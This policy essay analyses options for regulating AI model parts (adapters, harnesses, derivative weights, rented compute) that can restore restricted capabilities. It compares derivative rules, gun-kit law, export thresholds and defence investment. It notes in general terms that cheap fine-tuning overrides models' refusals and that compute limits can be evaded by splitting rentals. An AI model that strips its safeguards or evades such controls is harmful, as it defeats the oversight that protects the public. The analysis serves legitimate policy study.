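No single rule can stop lower-tier parts from repairing, extending and enabling a restricted capability. Rules work best on things that somebody still controls, such as hosted models, unpublished data and large amounts of computing power. They do little to prevent repairs that take few resources and use weights anyone can download. The most important decision about such weights is whether to publish them at all. After publication, the main protection is making misuse harder to carry out.

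### Restricting a model's descendants

A derivative rule gives any model built from restricted weights the same tier as the original. The AI Diffusion Rule did this on paper for fine-tuned copies made abroad. To help prevent repair, such a rule can't have a large allowance for added training, because it takes very little training to override a model's refusals. It should also explicitly cover adapters, since people make them from particular weights.

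Suppose a company has a licence to hold a restricted model, trains it to stop refusing requests, and sells the result. Under a derivative rule, the sale needs its own licence, and the government doesn't have to show that the new model is dangerous. The rule doesn't cover a harness or a dataset, because nobody makes those from the weights.

It can be hard to prove that one model was derived from another, and someone who steals a model won't apply for a licence. But light fine-tuning leaves most of a model's weights almost unchanged, so an investigator who has both files can often match them unless someone has deliberately disguised the copy. The rule would also mainly affect people who obey the law, such as cloud companies and model repositories that might otherwise host the modified copy. It would have no effect on models that were never restricted, such as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models,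 which are the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

Distillation is harder to classify because a model trained on another model's answers contains none of its weights but may gain much of its skill. A rule that covered every such model would include many ordinary ones, since AI-written text is now common on the web. The November 2026 rule on remote computing is narrower. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also requires a licence when someone uses the computing power to train or supply models for a company from China or another arms-embargoed country. That requirement depends on who receives the model, so officials don't have to trace which other models it learned from.

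### Treating a nearly complete kit as the finished product

American gun regulators faced a similar problem with weapons sold in pieces. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to hold a federal licence, check buyers' backgrounds, keep sales records and mark their products with serial numbers. Some companies sold kits that buyers finished at home to make untraceable "ghost guns". In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treated certain kits as firearms, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

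The Act defines a firearm to include any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. It separately includes a gun's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. Justice Neil Gorsuch's main example was a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". Everytown, a gun-control group, quotes his reasoning that the buyer must do some work before firing a shot, but the kit has all the necessary components and an obvious purpose. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit finished the gun in 21 minutes with common tools.

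The decision was limited. Gorsuch wrote that the Act covers "some" kits and unfinished frames, the ABA Journal reports. The challengers had attacked the whole rule, so the court did not have to decide for each product whether the Act covers it. The Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* notes that kits requiring more expertise or special tools may fall outside the ATF's power.

An AI version of this rule would treat an incomplete model as complete if outsiders could readily finish it. A developer could not publish a restricted model without a few of its layers and claim a lower tier, because the layer-deletion experiments suggest that outsiders could often repair the gap cheaply. The rule mainly addresses enabling, where one missing part keeps the rest from working. It could also cover repair if the law treated a model with an easily reversed safeguard as unfinished. The ATF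 decides what counts as "readily" by factors such as time, expertise, equipment, cost and the availability of missing parts. An AI regulator could measure most of these, and they closely resemble the user's budget in the formal test for a low-risk part.

The Federalist Society's *In Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Supreme Court Missed an Opportunity* objects that Congress repeatedly refused over more than fifty years to extend the Act to kits and precursor parts, and that an agency should therefore not make the change itself. The answer in the gun case was that the Act had contained the words about conversion since 1968. The AI laws discussed so far have no equivalent wording, so a legislature would probably have to add it.

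The comparison with gun kits also fails when the parts come from different people. A gun kit comes from one seller, but the developer of a general-purpose harness may never have heard of the adapter that makes it dangerous. A kit rule therefore suits a base model, an adapter and the software to run them only when one publisher offers them as a package.

### Counting parts together

The November 2026 rule on remote computing is the clearest example of a control that counts parts together. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Previously, a company that couldn't legally buy advanced chips could rent time on someone else's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export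 Control Landscape* (2026) had called such remote access "a path of least resistance".

The rule measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them would pass the threshold, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

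Linked data centres count as one. Suppose an operator has two sites that share work, and a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents 400 H100s at each:

400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP at one site

2 × 6,332,800 = 12,665,600 TPP at both

Each site is well below the threshold, but together they exceed it. The subsidiary counts because the rule is based on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter resolves the doubt.

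The rule also covers changes after delivery. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs permission if it starts using its chips to serve covered companies above the threshold, even if the original sale was legal. This improves on the "specially designed" test for weapon parts, which depends mostly on what the developer intended years earlier. Building a covered American chip into a foreign machine doesn't avoid the rule either, however small the chip's share of the machine's value.

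A customer may still be able to split its rentals, because under the rule's wording, three unlinked data centres that each provide 700 H100s would each stay below the threshold. The National Law Review also notes that the rule doesn't cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States. The rule's legal basis also remains in doubt. The bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access, but WilmerHale notes that the bill has not become law.

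Supporters can reply that although no threshold stops all splitting, dealing with several operators costs more and creates more records. Congress could also settle the question of authority by passing the bill.

Model parts are harder to add up than chips because they have no common unit. Two H100s have twice the TPP of one, but an adapter that raises a score by 15 points and a harness that raises it by 10 may raise it by 40 together. A regulator would therefore have to test them as a set. One workable rule would require anyone who publishes or recommends parts for use together to test and classify the combination. That would catch a company that splits a restricted system into modules, which is mainly a problem of extension, but would miss combinations that users discover for themselves.

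### Controlling users, hosts and computing power

Rules on end use and users restrict what particular people do with a part, while leaving it free for everyone else. They can apply to all three kinds of failure, because they cover a prohibited weapon whether someone built it by repairing a model, extending one or finding a missing component. They can also exempt harmless uses. Under the November rule, a data centre can serve a covered company without this licence if the computing is only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that ranks products in a shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement to the bureau.

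These rules fail when nobody can monitor the user. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cite the example of Meta in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used one for that purpose anyway.

Controls by nationality, by contrast, can affect far more people than intended. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted foreign nationals inside the United States from its controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on business. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic covered those foreign nationals, and the company switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, so changing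 the safeguard layer may have done more good than distinguishing between Americans and foreigners.

User controls are more practical for a company that can identify its customers. Even then, a customer can hide the purpose of a task by splitting it across models.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Hosting and computing power are two obvious candidates. A host can limit a customer's tools, attempts and fine-tuning, or close the account. These limits protect a model best before its weights are public, but they may still help afterwards, because large models are expensive to run and many people prefer to rent access. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service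 that passes customers' requests to hosted models. But a customer who loses access can move to another host or download a smaller model.

Computing limits matter much more for new models than for repaired ones. The table shows how long several tasks would take on 757 H100s, the most that fit under the American threshold. The times are based on an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, and they exclude loading the model and coordinating the chips.

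| Task | Computing used | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 14 seconds |
| Most expensive recovery in the filtered protein models | 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP | 80 seconds |
| Hypothetical recovery costing 0.4% of a 10^26 FLOP training run | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 15 days |
| Train a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 FLOP | just over a year |
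| Train a model at the former American threshold | 10^26 FLOP | more than 10 years |

The threshold would therefore seriously delay a company that wanted to train a frontier model, but the company could still repair almost any existing one. The same 757 chips could run 94 copies of Llama 3.1 405B at once, so the rule restricts mass use more than use by a small group of attackers.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have adapted to hardware limits. It attributes DeepSeek's cheap, strong model to better memory management and synthetic data rather than access to the most advanced hardware. This is a serious objection to any fixed threshold, because each efficiency gain lets a company do more with the same chips. But Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and efficiency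 gains also help companies that have plenty of chips. Moonshot expects that losing overseas computing would at least double the time between its major releases, which suggests that the amount of computing still matters.

### Changing tiers over time

A regulator could review tiers on a schedule and lower a part's tier once people can get an equally good substitute. This would remove restrictions that no longer work so that officials could focus on those that do, though it wouldn't directly block any of the three failures. The AI Diffusion Rule had a partly automatic version of this, because its control on closed weights exempted models no stronger than the best open one.

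Export controls on chips are a less encouraging precedent. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved some chips for China and Macau to case-by-case licensing. To qualify, a chip needed a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and had to meet a limit on memory speed, among other conditions. The change covered the H200, with a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X, with 20,919. The bureau justified it by the benefits of American leadership in AI, not by the existence of a foreign substitute. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the policy gives China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have, and that the licence conditions are hard to audit and enforce.

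That experience shows how commercial pressure could lead officials to keep loosening restrictions at regular reviews. A written test for what counts as a substitute would help, as would requiring officials to consider raising tiers as well as lowering them. But raising a tier can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, so opening a part by mistake does more harm than waiting unnecessarily. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking, so an annual review would often be too slow. It would be better to hold a review whenever a much stronger base model is released than on a fixed date.

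Özcan and colleagues propose applying tiers at the point of release, so that developers can publish a model as openly as its demonstrated safety justifies. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it under a system like those that medical databases such as UK Biobank use for sensitive records. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer would keep the model closed.

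The best time to deal with lower-tier parts restoring a restricted ability is before the weights are released, because the developer can still withhold them if fine-tuning brings a dangerous ability back. The developer can also test the model with existing adapters and harnesses. Özcan and colleagues ask research funders to find out which components contribute most to real risk, and under what conditions.

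The proposal only works fully if other developers follow it, because one company's caution can achieve little if a rival publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for weapons, while DeepSeek openly published an updated R1 that scored higher on a general index of ability. That index doesn't measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Safety tests also can't include future harnesses, so developers could use sandboxes for borderline cases and close them if better harnesses make a model dangerous.

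### The case against further restriction

Opponents of tighter rules argue that restrictions are certain to burden honest users and may offer little protection. Just Security says that export controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would defeat the main purpose of open access. It expects such controls to slow American innovation and weaken the country's lead in open-source AI while doing little about foreign risks or misuse inside the United States. It favors reviewing models one at a time.

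The costs would fall most heavily on small developers. A student who publishes an adapter can't afford the lawyers and licensing department that a large company can. If every useful combination needed approval, companies that already own closed models could gain customers simply because their competitors had stopped publishing. Özcan and colleagues note that open science produces large economic benefits, but acknowledge that few studies have measured the benefits of advanced open-weight models.

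Restrictions can also hinder safety research. Nearly all the experiments on repairing filtered or safety-trained models depended on weights that outsiders could modify. TamperBench, for example, would have been much harder to run if each of its models had required a licence. Read literally, the June order also barred Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to foreign government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, without permission. An exemption for safety testing could solve much of this, but the Wassenaar countries took four years to fix a similar problem for people who report software flaws.

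The United States also has little control over the supply of foreign open-weight models, so developers who lose access to an American model can use Qwen, GLM or Kimi. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that denying models to rivals keeps the United States ahead. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, however, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke describes a surprise Chinese proposal for new export controls. She thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply, although it isn't doing so now. Even if it did, the models already published would remain available.

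The constitutional objection is that publishing weights, code or research may be speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish Snuffle, his encryption program. A panel of federal appeal judges found the source code expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect it. As Lawfare explains, the court then withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, but the government settled first and allowed Bernstein to post the code. The opinion therefore has no legal force, but other courts have often cited it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

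This reasoning applies less clearly to weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read as ideas. Several writers in Lawfare disagreed about the merits of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but agreed that the First Amendment case against it was "quite weak". Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unsettled but still advises governments to build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

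When the government licenses publication, American law usually requires clear standards, a quick decision and access to a court, and requires the government to justify any refusal. The June letters to Anthropic set no general criteria, so they would be a poor model for such a system.

The free-speech argument is stronger for many lower-tier parts than for weights. A harness is source code, and a paper that explains how to train an adapter is plainly speech. A government might therefore be able to restrict a model's weights but not the published instructions for modifying them. Restrictions on chips avoid most of this problem because chips are not speech.

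These objections are strongest for parts that have good public substitutes and many harmless uses, and weaker for an unpublished dataset on making viruses more transmissible or a removable virology module that only its developer holds. A narrow rule for such restricted parts would have little effect on most researchers.

### Leaving parts open and strengthening defences

Governments could instead leave most parts open and spend more on preventing people from causing harm with them. In the formal test for a low-risk part, this raises the threshold T at which a capability becomes dangerous. For example, a model needs more skill to break into customers' networks if software companies fix flaws faster. And if companies that make DNA to order screen each request, someone who gets a useful answer about a virus is less likely to be able to make it.

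Only defence works equally well whether a capability came from a repaired model, a better harness or a missing part that someone found. It also covers foreign models and models that are already public. Özcan and colleagues recommend closer oversight of laboratory equipment and ingredients, stronger protection of sensitive biological and chemical databases, national systems for reporting AI incidents, and team exercises that simulate attacks with open-weight models. Some of these measures are also restrictions, but they apply at a later stage, where there are fewer legitimate users.

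Open parts can help defenders. For example, a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers to look for security flaws without sending private data to another company.

The main weakness is that attackers can move faster than defenders. Someone can download a new adapter in minutes, while a hospital may need months to replace an old system, and an attacker needs only one hospital that has fallen behind. The uneven results on hacking benchmarks also give some reason to doubt that better models will help attackers and defenders equally. For a new virus, many people might die before even a good response arrived.

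Defence is therefore a better reason to open a part when the harm is limited or reversible, as with many kinds of fraud, than when one successful attack could be catastrophic. Özcan and colleagues support investing in defence but say it must reinforce controls on advanced AI, not replace them. Since some capable open-weight models can't be recalled, governments need much of this investment whichever other rules they choose.

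### The options and the three kinds of failure

The table treats hosting and computing power separately because they have different effects.

| Option | Repair | Extend | Enable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict derivatives | Useful for restricted weights; no effect on models published freely | Covers adapters made from restricted weights, but not harnesses or tools | Little effect |
| Count parts together | Useful if one publisher offers the parts as a set | Most useful here, because parts that look minor alone may be powerful together | Limits access to large groups of rented chips |
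| Treat nearly complete kits as complete | Possible if the law counts an easily reversed safeguard as unfinished work | Little effect | Useful if one supplier provides nearly everything |
| Control uses and users | Works only if someone can identify the user and the purpose | Same limit | Same limit, though sellers of scarce parts can check buyers |
| Change tiers on a schedule | No direct protection; removes restrictions that have stopped working | Can respond to better base models, but can't recall old copies | Can follow the arrival of substitutes |
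| Control hosting | Strong while weights stay on a server, weak once they are public | Host can limit tools and attempts | Host can withhold modules and databases |
| Control computing power | Very weak, because most repairs are cheap | Limits long runs and mass use | Strong for training large models, weak for small ones |
| Release after demonstrated safety | Strong before publication if tests include fine-tuning | Partial, because better harnesses may appear later | Partial, because missing parts may become available |
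| Invest in defence | Reduces harm without preventing repair | Reduces harm without preventing extension | Can block the last physical steps, such as obtaining DNA |
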